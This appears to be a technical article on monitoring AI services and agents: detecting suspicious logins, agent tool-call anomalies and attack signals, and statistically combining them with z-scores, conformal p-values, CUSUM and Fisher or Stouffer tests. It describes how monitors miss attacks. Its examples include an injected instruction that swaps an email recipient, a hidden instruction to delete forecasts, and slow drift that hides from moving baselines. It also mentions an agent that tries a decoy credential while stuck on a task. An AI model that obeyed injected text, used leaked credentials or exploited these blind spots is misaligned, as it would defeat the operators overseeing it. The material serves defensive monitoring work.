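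Software updates are a frequent harmless cause of anomalies. When developers reword a log message, the old message type disappears and a new one appears thousands of times an hour. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on language models for log analysis, describes this drift and a shortage of labelled examples as persistent problems. It also notes that the most informative lines are often rare and buried among routine messages.

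A login with a stolen password looks normal in the logs, and an attacker who tries one password per account per hour may barely change the number of failed logins. Prompt injection can be just as hard to find, because the logs may record that the assistant opened a document but not the instructions hidden in it.

*From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) compares three approaches to detecting suspicious logins. Wazuh, a security monitoring program, uses written rules. The anomaly detector in OpenSearch, a search and analysis program, uses a statistical method related to isolation forest. The third approach is to ask a language model whether a described pattern of logins is normal. The researchers generated login activity on one laptop, with separate virtual machines for the attacker, the target and the monitoring software, and condensed it into 75 scenarios. They labelled 51 as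 anomalous, including 20 borderline cases, and 24 as normal.

| Detector | Anomalous scenarios caught (of 51) | Borderline ones among them (of 20) | False alarms (of 24 normal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Wazuh (rules) | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenSearch (statistics) | 13 | 3 | 0 |

The two best language models caught at least twice as many anomalies as Wazuh's rules or OpenSearch's statistical methods, but they had an easier task. They received written descriptions of events already picked out of the log, such as several failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address, while Wazuh and OpenSearch had to find the relevant events themselves. The models' instructions also listed seven warning signs, including perfectly regular timing and logins from places too far apart, and explained the severity scale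 used for the labels.

GPT-OSS gave a valid answer for only 22 of the 75 scenarios. Henshaw and Karmakar counted an invalid answer as a miss when the scenario was anomalous but, in their table, as correct when it was normal. Their figures imply that the model gave only five valid answers for normal scenarios, so its record of no false alarms is based on those five. It was right in 21 of its 22 valid answers, so its main problem was following the required answer format.

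The false alarm rates are also very uncertain because there were only 24 normal scenarios. Two false alarms in 24 would mean about 83 for every 1,000 normal cases, which few security teams could handle. About two thirds of the scenarios were anomalous, but attacks on a real service are rare, so precision would be much lower there. The results justify trying a language model as an extra check on a company's own logs, which is the role the researchers propose.

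### An agent's steps and tool calls

An agent's record can include the user's requests, the model's outputs, and each tool call with its arguments and result. A company can use this record to track the number of steps in a session, the order of tool calls, the share of calls that repeat an earlier one, and the number of tokens used. The record covers actions that may not appear in the inputs or system logs.

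Google's Agent Anomaly Detection analyses such records for agents on Google's platform. It entered private preview in September 2026, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announce no wider release between 30 September and 23 November. According to Pogorelec's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (2026), a statistical pass that needs little computing power covers all traffic and flags unusual sessions, which a language model then examines in depth. Another layer can analyse individual tool calls and their history within a session, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*. The system looks for misused tools, abused privileges, failures that spread between agents, agents that abandon their role, and excessive computing use.

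Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that can list a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly, each time starting further down the list, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. This may cause no error and break no explicit policy, so neither an error counter nor a permission check would detect it. The pattern of calls is still unusual. The user may be a competitor copying the catalogue or an employee preparing the annual stocktake, and the tool calls could be identical in both cases. A language model can check the conversation for a stated reason, but a competitor can invent one.

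Checking flagged sessions with a language model reduces false alarms but can also dismiss some attacks that the statistical pass caught. Suppose, hypothetically, that the statistical pass flags 1% of normal sessions and 80% of attacks, and the language model then clears 90% of the flagged normal sessions and confirms 90% of the flagged attacks. Out of 10,000 normal sessions, 100 reach the language model and 10 remain as false alarms. The detection rate is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. A better language model could raise the detection rate to 80% at most, because it never receives the attacks that the statistical pass missed.

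Google Cloud's overview gives no detection or false alarm rates. According to its developer reference, each finding has a score from 0 to 1 for the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. An operator should check whether about 80% of sessions scored 0.8 are anomalous before treating the score as a probability. The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but the agent may have sent a harmful email before anyone sees the finding.

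Google's system requires the operator to record the full text of prompts and answers. Salesforce, which hosts agents for other companies, chose to monitor what agents do without reading customers' prompts. The conference summary of *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a talk by Rittinghouse and Huang (2026), reports that their system reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts, or less than one per 60,000 prompts. Analysts can investigate that many alerts, but we can't tell from this number how many of the alerts were correct or how many attacks the system missed.

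Harmless changes to the agent also shift these measurements. A new model may need six tool calls for a task that used to take three, so the company has to collect a new baseline each time it changes the model. An attack that slightly changes one action can leave the measurements almost the same. If an injected instruction replaces the recipient of an email the user asked for, the agent still calls the same tools in the same order and uses almost the same number of tokens. To catch this attack, the company has to compare the recipient with the user's request.

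### Signs of attack

An adversarial signal counts events that point to a deliberate attempt to misuse or break into the system. Signals that normal use rarely sets off deserve more weight, so the table lists signals from rarest to most common in normal use. This order comes from reasoning about what ordinary users and programs do, and it could differ for a particular service.

| Signal | Innocent cause | Attack that avoids it |
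|---|---|---|
| Use of a decoy credential | The security team scans for leaked keys and tests those it finds | The attacker never finds the decoy |
| Denied permission | Nobody updated the permission list for a new tool | The attacker misuses an action that the assistant is allowed to take |
| Prompt-injection hit | A customer uploads an article about prompt injection | The instruction uses wording unlike the classifier's training examples |
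| Jailbreak hit | A novelist asks for a villain's plan | The user splits a harmful request into harmless parts |
| Failed login | A user mistypes a password | The attacker has stolen a working password |
| Near-identical queries | A program sends the same template every minute | The attacker varies the wording and spreads the queries over many accounts |

A decoy credential is a password or key that looks real but opens nothing. The company leaves one in a configuration file or document store and records every attempt to use it. No customer or program needs it, so the normal count is zero and a single use deserves investigation. The company's own agent may have found the key while stuck on a task and tried it, which the operator would want to know even if no attacker was involved. A count of zero is only weak evidence that there was no attack, since many attacks never involve the decoy.

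Google sells detectors for other acts that a customer-service agent should almost never perform. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists a detector for commands that search for keys and passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* mentions monitoring for connections to known malicious addresses and for reverse shells, which let an outsider run commands on the machine. An agent that writes software may search for keys as part of its job, so its normal rate of such searches would be higher.

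Denied permissions rank second when a fixed rule decides what the assistant may do, because each denial then records a real attempt to do something forbidden. Innocent denials are easy to recognise because they often follow a software release and concern the same action.

Some newer systems use a language model to decide which actions to block. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) describes a judge that compares each proposed tool call with the user's request and with company rules written in plain language. In one example, a finance team's agent reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete draft forecasts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user didn't ask for it and no policy allows it. A Google engineer warns in the article that the verdicts may vary and recommends a trial run before the judge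 starts blocking calls. These denials therefore include the judge's errors, and the fictional company should count them separately from its permission system's denials.

Google Cloud (2026) provides a ready-made metric that splits calls into allowed and denied, but changing a setting can alter it. Since October 2026, operators have been able to turn off the comparison with the user's request, according to Google Cloud's release notes. Doing so might reduce denials even if the number of attacks stays the same. If an operator sets this option explicitly, the logs record which setting was in force, so an analyst can check.

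Prompt-injection classifiers scan far more material than a permission system, and they have to judge its meaning. The fictional company's classifier produces 20 hits in a normal window, or one for every 500 requests. Ordinary business text often contains instructions, and a phrase such as "disregard my previous email" resembles an injection. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan web pages, emails and files before they reach the part of Gemini that plans its actions. Because no detector catches every attempt, Google also uses fixed rules to restrict the addresses that Gemini can open or send information to. An attempt to reach a forbidden address is a useful signal even if the classifier missed the text that caused it.

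In a jailbreak, the user tries to talk the model into breaking its own rules. Jailbreak hits rank below injection hits because many people try jailbreaks out of curiosity, and even correctly detected attempts usually pose little danger to the computing environment. An injection hidden in a document more often means somebody is trying to act through another person's assistant.

Failed logins happen all day on any service with human users, and a single phone with an outdated password can produce dozens. But a customer is more likely to mistype a password than to invent a user name, so the company should count attempts on non-existent accounts separately. In Henshaw and Karmakar's test, Wazuh raised 644 alerts for attempts to log in as users who didn't exist and only 6 under its general rule for failed user logins. The researchers generated the attacks themselves, so these counts don't show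 what to expect on a normal day.

Near-identical queries come last because software produces them constantly. Scheduled jobs send the same text with a new date, and programs repeat requests that have timed out, so an overload can increase the number of near-identical queries without any attacker. An attacker may send hundreds of small variations on one prompt to find a version that gets past a filter. The company can compare the embeddings of requests from the same account and count how many nearly match an earlier one. Nearly all of a customer's daily requests may match if its software fills in a template, but even twenty matches in five minutes would be strange for a person typing questions by hand.

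## Putting different signals on a common scale

In its bad window, the fictional company counted 190 anomalous requests, 36 injection hits and 95 failures, and work stalled for 10% of the time. The sum of readings like these depends on their units. For example, if one window has 50 failures and a delay of 2 seconds, and another has 60 failures and a delay of half a second, the totals are 52 and 60.5, so the second window looks worse. If the delay is measured in milliseconds instead, the totals are 2,050 and 560, so the first window looks worse.

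Engineers put signals on a common scale by converting each reading into a measure of how unusual it is for that signal. The crudest conversion needs only a preset limit, while the most informative needs readings from many past time windows and a record of which windows the system was under stress in.

### Fixed limits and z-scores

The simplest method divides a reading *x* by a fixed limit *L*. If the company accepts at most 100 failed requests per window, 95 failures become 0.95. This works from the first day, and it makes sense when the limit comes from outside the data, such as the size of a GPU's memory or a response time promised in a contract. Otherwise the limit is a guess, and a limit of 100 failures becomes twice as strict when traffic doubles. Two signals at 0.95 also may not be equally alarming, since memory can be 95% full all afternoon by design, while 95 failures are rare.

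A z-score uses the signal's own history. It subtracts the mean μ of the baseline readings and divides by their standard deviation σ, which is the spread in the company's records:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

| Signal | Excess over the usual level | Spread | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous requests | 90 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Prompt-injection hits | 16 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Stalled time (percentage points) | 6 | 2 | 3.0 |
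| Failed requests | 45 | 15 | 3.0 |

All four readings now have the same unit, so the company can compare them and, with some care, add them.

The result is only as good as the baseline. NIST's *What are outliers in the data?* leaves it to the analyst to decide what counts as abnormal, which requires describing the normal observations first. If the baseline still includes an earlier attack, the analyst has described a mixture of normal and attacked windows as normal.

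Turning a z-score into a probability requires assuming that the readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). If they do, about one reading in 370 falls more than three standard deviations from the mean, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. Half of these are high readings, or about one in 741. The company takes 1,152 readings a day (four signals in 288 windows), so an alarm on every z-score above 3 would sound about 1.6 times a day even when nothing is wrong. Real counts will probably cause more false alarms, because they can't fall below zero but can rise far above the mean.

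### Why counts vary more than expected

The z-score of 3.0 for anomalous requests depends on the measured spread of 30. If the flags were independent, the spread would be 9.95 and the z-score would be 90/9.95, or 9.0. On the bell curve, a reading that high should happen by chance about one time in ten billion billion, while a z-score of 3.0 should happen every few days.

With the smaller spread, an alarm set at a z-score of 3 would go off at 130 flagged requests, only one measured spread above the usual level. About 16% of normal windows exceed that, which would cause about 46 false alarms a day.

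Batches, such as one customer's fifty scanned contracts, could account for the whole difference. If flagged requests always came in batches of nine, the variance (the square of the spread) would be nine times as large, and the spread would be 30 instead of 10. The chance of a flag also changes from window to window, for example because some hours bring more foreign-language documents. This variation adds to the variance from chance. For it alone to raise the variance from 100 to the observed 900, the expected count would have to vary between windows with a spread of about 28.

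Either mechanism could explain the company's figures, and the count alone can't distinguish them. Sorting the flags by customer would help, since batches come from a few accounts. Failures cluster too, because one broken tool affects every request that needs it. The measured spread of 15 is about twice the 7 that independent failures would give.

### When old incidents distort the baseline

The mean and standard deviation are both sensitive to the extreme readings they are supposed to help find. Suppose a new service has only ten windows of history, with 27, 35, 41, 46, 50, 50, 54, 61, 69 and 500 failures, the last during an outage. The mean is 93 and the standard deviation is 143, so a new reading of 95 has a z-score of 0.01 and looks normal, even though it is well above the other nine readings.

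The robust z-score replaces the mean with the median (the middle reading) and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median of the readings' distances from their median.

$$M = \frac{0.6745\,(x-\text{median})}{\text{MAD}}$$

The ten windows have a median of 50 and a MAD of 10, so 95 failures give an *M* of 0.6745 × 45/10, or about 3.0. The outage could have caused 5,000 failures without changing this result. The constant 0.6745 makes *M* agree with *z* for normally distributed data, whose MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations. In *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggested treating readings with *M* above 3.5 or below −3.5 as outliers.

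The method stops being robust when half the baseline readings are bad, because the median may then be a bad reading. The formula also fails for signals that are nearly always zero, such as uses of a decoy credential. More than half the readings are identical, so the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. For such a signal, a fixed limit of one use works better than any statistic. *M* still measures distance in spreads, so converting it to a probability again requires assuming a bell curve.

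### Ranks and conformal p-values

A rank makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The company calculates the share of its past normal windows that had a reading at least as high as the new one. This share is an empirical p-value, an estimate of how often a normal window would look this bad. Suppose that nine of the 2,800 windows its engineers labelled as normal had 95 or more failures. The share is 9/2,800, or 0.32%, while the bell curve would have predicted about four such windows.

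All readings above the highest one on record get a share of zero, whether the company sees 300 failures or 3,000. Zero is also too confident, since a finite record can't show that something never happens. The conformal p-value corrects this by counting the new reading among those at least as high as itself:

$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of reference readings} \ge x)}{n+1}$$

Here *n* is the number of reference readings. For 95 failures, the formula gives 10/2,801, or 0.36%. On the bell curve, that corresponds to a z-score of 2.7, slightly less alarming than the 3.0 calculated from the mean and spread.

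The small correction guarantees that, for any chosen level *t*, a new normal reading gets a p-value of *t* or less with probability at most *t*. This is because, if the new reading comes from the same source as the 2,800 old ones and all the readings are independent, it is equally likely to take any of the 2,801 places in the ranking. Its chance of being among the 28 highest is therefore 28/2,801, just under 1%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

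*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies how this works when the reading is an anomaly detector's score. The detector can be a black box, but the reference scores have to come from clean observations that were not used to train it. The company would train its isolation forest on half of its normal requests and rank new scores against the scores of the other half.

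The guarantee is an average over all the reference sets the company might have collected, but the company has only one. Bates and colleagues show that with 100 reference readings, a limit meant to flag 10% of normal readings has a non-negligible chance of flagging more than 15%. With 1,600 readings, it is very unlikely to flag more than 12%. Strict limits need more data because few reference readings lie beyond them. At a limit of 1%, the false alarm rate could quite possibly exceed 1.5% even with 1,600 readings. The relative error is roughly 1/√(*nt*), which is about 19% for the company's 2,800 readings and a limit of 1%, so the true rate is typically between 0.8% and 1.2%.

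Bates and colleagues also propose larger, more cautious p-values, for which the guarantee holds in a chosen share of possible reference sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 readings, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038. A real problem therefore has to be more extreme before it raises an alarm.

If the shared reference set happens to be unusually quiet, all new windows look worse. Their p-values are therefore correlated, but Fisher's test, a standard formula for pooling p-values, treats them as independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that a pooled test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 20.5% of the time when there are three times as many new readings as reference readings.

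The assumption behind the guarantee also fits a hosted service poorly. A busy hour affects twelve consecutive windows, making them resemble each other, so 2,800 windows carry less information than 2,800 independent readings. Tomorrow's traffic may also come from a different source than last week's. Developers of autonomous systems often assume that the source stays the same. Hodge and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption, and a system in the open world will eventually violate it.

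### Readings without precedent

With 2,800 reference readings, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/2,801. To set an alarm limit that normal windows exceed once in 10,000, a company therefore has to extrapolate beyond its records. Dutch engineers faced this problem after the North Sea storm of 1953, when they needed to know how high to build dikes so that the sea would almost never rise above them.

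Extreme value theory gives an answer. For most distributions, the amounts by which readings exceed a high threshold *t* follow roughly the same family of curves, the generalised Pareto distributions, whatever the rest of the data look like. Two numbers describe a curve in this family. The scale σ (here not the standard deviation) measures how large the excesses usually are, and the shape γ how slowly very large ones become rarer. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, use this to set alarm limits automatically:

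1. Take about 1,000 readings, and set *t* at a level that only 2% of them exceed.
2. Subtract *t* from the readings above it, and find the σ and γ that fit these excesses best.
3. Choose a small probability *q*, and compute the limit *z*<sub>q</sub> that a normal reading should exceed with that probability.

$$z_q \approx t + \frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{qn}{N_t}\right)^{-\gamma} - 1\right]$$

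Here *n* is the number of readings and *N*<sub>t</sub> is the number above *t*. Suppose that 56 of the company's 2,800 normal windows had more than 80 failures, and that the best fit is σ = 8 and γ = 0.1. For *q* = 1/10,000, the fraction *qn*/*N*<sub>t</sub> is 0.005 and the limit is 136 failures. A normal window should exceed this limit about once in 35 days. The bad window's 95 failures are far below it, so on this scale they are unusual but not extreme.

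The limit depends heavily on γ. It would be 122 failures with γ = 0 and 184 with γ = 0.3. The 56 excesses are too few to rule out either value. A lower *t* would supply more excesses, but some would be ordinary readings, to which the theory doesn't apply.

Siffer and colleagues tested the method on network traffic recorded over two days in August 2012. They tracked the share of SYN packets, which ask to open a connection and which attackers send in large numbers when they scan a network for weak points. The program set its first limit from the last 1,000 readings of one day and then ran on the next day's traffic. It caught 86% of the malicious traffic with less than 4% false positives. These percentages refer to all the connections in the flagged 50-millisecond windows, so they can't be compared directly with the chosen *q* of 1/10,000. The test covered only one signal and one kind of attack,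 which raises that signal sharply.

The method assumes independent readings from a distribution that doesn't change, although the paper describes it as making no assumption about the distribution. The method also leaves flagged readings out of later updates. That keeps attacks out of the baseline, but after a harmless permanent jump in the readings, the alarm would keep sounding until somebody restarted the program.

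### From unusual to probably stressed

A p-value of 0.36% means that 0.36% of normal windows look at least this bad. People easily misread it as a 0.36% chance that the window is normal. Calculating that chance requires comparing normal windows with stressed ones, which is only possible with a record of which windows were stressed.

The company has ten days of labeled windows, 80 stressed and 2,800 normal. It can count how many of the windows with a z-score for failures between 2.5 and 3.5 were stressed. If 12 out of 30 were, a new reading in this range has a 40% chance of coming from a stressed window. If the company converts stalled time the same way, 40% means the same chance of stress for both signals, which other conversions don't guarantee.

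With only thirty windows, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 25% to 58%. A common improvement is isotonic regression, which fits one curve through all the labelled windows and requires only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, fitted such a curve to simulated runs of AI agents. Its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 3 percentage points on average. The simulator constructed the signals directly, without running a language model, so operators of a real service shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

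Calibrated probabilities also go out of date when stress becomes more or less common. If it became ten times rarer and nothing else changed, the 12 stressed windows in the example would shrink to 1.2 against the same 18 normal ones, and the 40% would fall to about 6%. Wrong labels also distort the probabilities. If the engineers recorded attacks as busy hours, the curve would reproduce their mistake.

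### Daily cycles and window length

The fictional company's steady 10,000 requests per window is a simplification, since most services are busier by day than by night. Suppose a service's queue averages 4 requests at night, with a spread of 1, and 16 by day, with a spread of 3. The mean over the whole day is 10, so a queue of 10 requests at three in the morning has a z-score of 0, although it is six spreads above normal for that hour. The lecture notes *Descriptive Statistics-Based Methods for Outlier Detection in Time Series* recommend a separate z-score for each season, giving the example of 75°F, which is unremarkable over a whole year but very strange in January.

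Keeping a separate baseline for each of the 168 hours in a week leaves few readings for each. After four weeks, the company would have 48 five-minute readings for Tuesdays between two and three o'clock, and the smallest possible conformal p-value would be 1/49, or about 2%. As a compromise, the company can subtract the typical level for the hour, divide by the typical spread for the hour, and rank the results from all hours together. Public holidays still need separate treatment, because a Monday without office workers looks like a fault.

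A failure rate is less reliable when there are few requests. Two failures among 200 requests at night is 1%, the same as 100 among 10,000, but the smaller sample often reaches 1% by chance.

A longer window gives a steadier count, but it delays the alarm and dilutes short incidents. The company expects 100 flagged requests in five minutes, and if flags were independent, that count would vary by 10%. In 30 seconds it would expect 10 flags, varying by 32%, and a single upload of fifty contracts would swamp the count. However, a one-minute burst that triples the failures raises a five-minute count by 40% and an hourly count by only 3%. Longer windows also steady the count less than the formula for independent events predicts, because a busy spell can affect a whole hour. A company can use both a short and a long window, though each additional alarm adds false alarms.

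### Small rises that last

A rise of 1.5 spreads is unremarkable in one window but notable if it lasts all afternoon. If the alarm is set at a z-score of 3, each window during such a rise has about a 7% chance of triggering it, so the company would wait 75 minutes on average for an alarm. Two methods from factory quality control shorten the wait by carrying information from one window to the next.

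The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, blends each new reading with the previous average. Roberts introduced it in 1959, according to Maghsoodloo's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average (EWMA) Control Charts* (2013). With *z*<sub>t</sub> as the z-score in window *t*, the update is

$$G_t = w\,z_t + (1-w)\,G_{t-1}$$

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. At *w* = 0.2, the newest reading counts for 20%, the one before for 16%, the next for 12.8%, and so on. *EWMACHART Statement*, in the manual for the statistics program SAS, equates a weight of 2/(*k* + 1) with a plain average over *k* readings, so 0.2 corresponds to nine windows, or 45 minutes. Averaging also reduces random variation: for independent readings, the spread of *G* settles at √(*w*/(2 − *w*)) times the original, which here is one third. An alarm set at three times this smaller spread sounds when *G* exceeds 1.0.

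The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excesses and subtracts a small allowance κ each time:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa)$$

The alarm sounds when *S* passes a limit *h*. In normal windows *z* averages zero, so the allowance keeps pulling the sum back down, and the maximum stops it from going below zero and storing up credit against a later rise. A usual choice for κ is half the rise that the operator wants to detect. If every reading were exactly 1.5 spreads above normal from some moment on, the two methods would develop like this:

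| Windows since the rise began | EWMA with *w* = 0.2 (alarm above 1.0) | CUSUM with κ = 0.5 (alarm above 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 5.0 |

Both trigger an alarm after 25 minutes. The advantage is largest for modest changes, and SAS's *XCHART Statement* reports that CUSUM beats single-reading limits for changes of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. The simple limit is better for a short spike. A single z-score of 3.5 would trigger an alarm set at 3, but it adds only 0.7 to the EWMA and 3.0 to the CUSUM, too little to trigger either.

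CUSUM can also be slow to recover. An hour at a z-score of 3 brings the sum to 30. If the sum then falls by 0.5 per normal window, it stays above the limit for more than four hours after the trouble ends. Operators can avoid this by resetting the sum after each alarm or capping it.

Published tables for choosing *h* usually assume independent readings. In real traffic, a busy spell raises the readings in many windows in a row, and the sum climbs as it would during a fault. Setting the limit from the service's own records avoids this assumption. For AI agents, Dubey runs the monitor on healthy runs, notes the highest score in each, and chooses a limit that only 5% of those scores exceed. The company could do the same with normal days.

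### How a moving baseline hides slow change

A service changes over time, so many monitoring systems recompute the baseline from recent data. This keeps out-of-date baselines from causing false alarms, but it also hides slow deterioration. If a signal grows by 1% a day, it stays about 4% above its average over the previous seven days, even though it rises by 35% in a month.

For the company's failed requests, which start at 50 with a spread of 15, the two kinds of baseline give these z-scores:

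| Day | Failures per window | z-score against the original baseline | z-score against the previous seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 122 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

CUSUM doesn't help when z-scores are computed against the moving baseline, because a steady 0.2 or 0.3 is below the allowance of 0.5. Against the original baseline, the average z-score passes 0.5 after about two weeks, and the sum then climbs steadily.

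Siffer and colleagues adapt their method to signals whose normal level changes by subtracting a moving average of recent normal readings and applying the extreme-value limit to the remainder. They ran it on the share price of the French power company EDF on the day in February 2017 when an explosion at one of its nuclear plants became public, and it flagged the fall. It would probably have missed a decline of the same size over several months. The moving average excludes flagged readings, so sudden jumps don't distort it, but a slow change is never flagged and becomes part of the average.

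A company can keep both baselines. The recent one works well for detecting sudden trouble. The fixed one comes from a period when engineers tested the service and found it healthy, and it changes only when somebody decides that the new level is acceptable and records why. Comparing the two once a day would reveal the 35% rise. It would also make it harder for an attacker to avoid detection by raising a signal slowly.

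### Using a baseline from another model

In a study of 2,823 recorded agent runs in 25 datasets, Dubey measured what happens when a monitor keeps its old baseline after a change of language model. His monitor tracks the text an agent produces at each step, the model's uncertainty about its words, and facts about tool calls such as errors. It learns from healthy runs to predict the next step, divides each prediction error by the error's usual spread, and accumulates the results with CUSUM.

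In one comparison, Dubey calibrated the monitor on agents that used Qwen 2.5 7B and applied it to agents that used Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and plan for injecting failures. The AUROC was 0.527, hardly better than chance, and the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating on the Llama agents raised the AUROC to 0.885, which shows that the failures were detectable and that the Qwen baseline had caused the poor result.

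A better alarm limit could have reduced the false alarms but not improved the AUROC. The monitor ranked the runs wrongly because steps that were unusual for one model were ordinary for the other. The comparison involves one pair of small models in a single-author preprint, so the exact figures may not apply to other systems. A similar test within one model family, from Qwen 2.5 7B to the 3B version, also gave an AUROC near chance. That test is weaker evidence about baselines, since recalibration brought the AUROC only to 0.556.

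When a monitor is moved to a new system, it can still rank runs usefully even if its alarm limit no longer works well. On 1,882 runs from another project's agents, Dubey's monitor reached an AUROC of 0.745, but it caught only 4.8% of failures at the limit meant to allow 5% false alarms. Short runs may explain much of this, because 61% of the failures ended within three steps of the first error, which left CUSUM little time to build up.

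Fitting Dubey's monitor takes 1.7 seconds, so nearly all the work of recalibrating it is collecting healthy runs. For its window-based signals, the fictional company would need about three and a half days to gather 1,000 readings from a new model. It could do this before the switch by sending the new model copies of real requests with the email tool disconnected, although this would change some of the readings. The monitor can raise false alarms even with a matching baseline. In 55 runs with a setting that makes the model's wording more random, it raised false alarms on 36%, even though Dubey had built the baseline from healthy runs with the same setting.

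## Combining the signals into one estimate

In the bad window, anomalous requests, stalled time and failed requests each have a z-score of 3, and injection hits have a z-score of 2. Chance alone would produce such a window every 15 hours or once in 500 years, depending on the rule the company uses to combine the scores. The rules differ mainly in their assumptions about how the signals are correlated, and the simpler ones don't distinguish between an overload, a fault and an attack.

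### The largest signal and the weighted sum

The simplest rule keeps the worst reading and ignores the others. Its smallest p-value (the share of normal windows that look at least this bad) is 0.135% for a z-score of 3. Four signals give chance four opportunities per window, so the company should multiply by four:

$$p = k \times \min(p_1,\dots,p_k)$$

The result is 0.54%, or one normal window in 185, about one every 15 hours. The correction is safe even when the signals move closely together, though it is then too cautious. But it ignores agreement between signals, so one signal at 3 and three at 0 give the same result as four signals at 3.

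A weighted sum uses every reading:

$$S = w_1z_1 + \dots + w_kz_k$$

If the company gives injection hits a weight of 0.4 and the other three signals 0.2 each, *S* is 2.6. An average of independent z-scores varies less than a single z-score does. Here its standard deviation is 0.53, so 2.6 is nearly five standard deviations above normal. A dashboard that shows the average on the scale of a z-score will therefore understate the evidence, because 2.6 will look milder than a single reading of 3.

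In a weighted sum, calm signals also offset a bad one. With equal weights, one signal at 6 and three at 0 average 1.5, the same as four mild signals at 1.5. Each additional calm signal lowers the average further.

Some evidence from working AI systems suggests that combining scores helps. In *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) examined four open-source systems, for driving, object tracking, speech recognition and dialogue. They fed the systems artificially corrupted data and measured how unusual the inputs looked to each module and how uncertain its outputs were. They then used simple combinations of these scores to reject unreliable cases, which improved performance on corrupted data by up to 38%. That figure is the best result from many experiments, and a system that is allowed to reject hard cases has an easier task.

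When one module's uncertainty rose, another's didn't always rise, so the scores weren't fully redundant. Only some modules' scores correlated strongly with errors in the final output, which is a reason to doubt that all the scores should be weighted equally.

### Stouffer's and Fisher's methods

Stouffer's method adds the z-scores and divides by the spread that their sum would have if they were independent:

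$$Z = \frac{z_1+\dots+z_k}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The bad window's z-scores add up to 11. The sum of four independent z-scores has a variance of 4, so its standard deviation is 2. Dividing 11 by 2 gives *Z* = 5.5. If *Z* is normally distributed, a value at least that high would occur by chance about once in 53 million windows, or once in 500 years.

Fisher's method starts from the p-values and in effect multiplies them:

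$$X = -2\,(\ln p_1 + \dots + \ln p_k)$$

If the signals are independent, *X* follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom. The bad window's *X* of 47.2 then gives a combined p-value of about 1.4 in ten million, so chance alone would produce a window this extreme about once in 68 years.

Fisher's method reacts more strongly than Stouffer's to a single extreme reading. With one signal at 6 and three at 0, Stouffer's *Z* is only 3.0, which chance produces every two or three days. Under Fisher's method, chance would produce a result this extreme only once in 34 years, because one tiny p-value can dominate the product. Stouffer's method therefore suits problems that raise every signal a little, but it can miss an attack that shows up in only one. Fisher's method detects that attack, but it also raises an alarm when a single sensor breaks and sends bad readings.

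### Counting one fact twice

Both methods assume that the signals are independent in normal windows, but slow servers raise both stalls and failures, and unfamiliar text can set off both detectors. If two z-scores *i* and *j* have correlation ρ<sub>ij</sub>, the spread of the sum is larger, and Stouffer's formula becomes

$$Z = \frac{z_1+\dots+z_k}{\sqrt{k + 2\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}}}$$

If each of the six pairs of signals has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the sum is 4 + 2 × 6 × 0.5 = 10, and the same readings give a *Z* of 3.48 instead of 5.5. Chance would produce a *Z* of 3.48 about once in two weeks, but would almost never produce one of 5.5.

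Adding correlated signals without the correction makes the error worse. If the company adds the ratio of attempts to requests, which rises and falls with failures, and it is also at 3, the uncorrected *Z* rises to 6.3, a level expected once in about 50,000 years, even though the new signal adds almost no information. With the correction, even a hundred signals at 3 with pairwise correlations of 0.5 give a *Z* of only 4.2, compared with 30 from the uncorrected formula.

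The company can estimate the correlations from its normal windows, but an average correlation may understate how often the signals spike together. It is safer to compute the combined score for each of the 2,800 normal windows and rank the new score among them. If four of those windows had a total of 11 or more, the conformal p-value would be 5/2,801, or 0.18%, and would reflect any dependence between the signals. But this ranking can't confirm the figures in years, which extend far beyond the company's records and depend on the far tail of a bell curve.

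### The Cauchy combination

Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, proposed a rule that tolerates dependence without an estimate of the correlations. With equal weights, it works as follows:

1. Convert each p-value into *t* = tan(π(½ − *p*)). A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, and very small p-values become very large numbers.
2. Average the results to get *T*.
3. Convert back with *p* = ½ − arctan(*T*)/π.

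For the bad window, the three p-values of 0.135% transform to about 236 each, and the 2.3% p-value for injection hits transforms to 14. The average of the four is 180, which gives a combined p-value of 0.18%. Chance alone would produce a p-value this low about once every two days.

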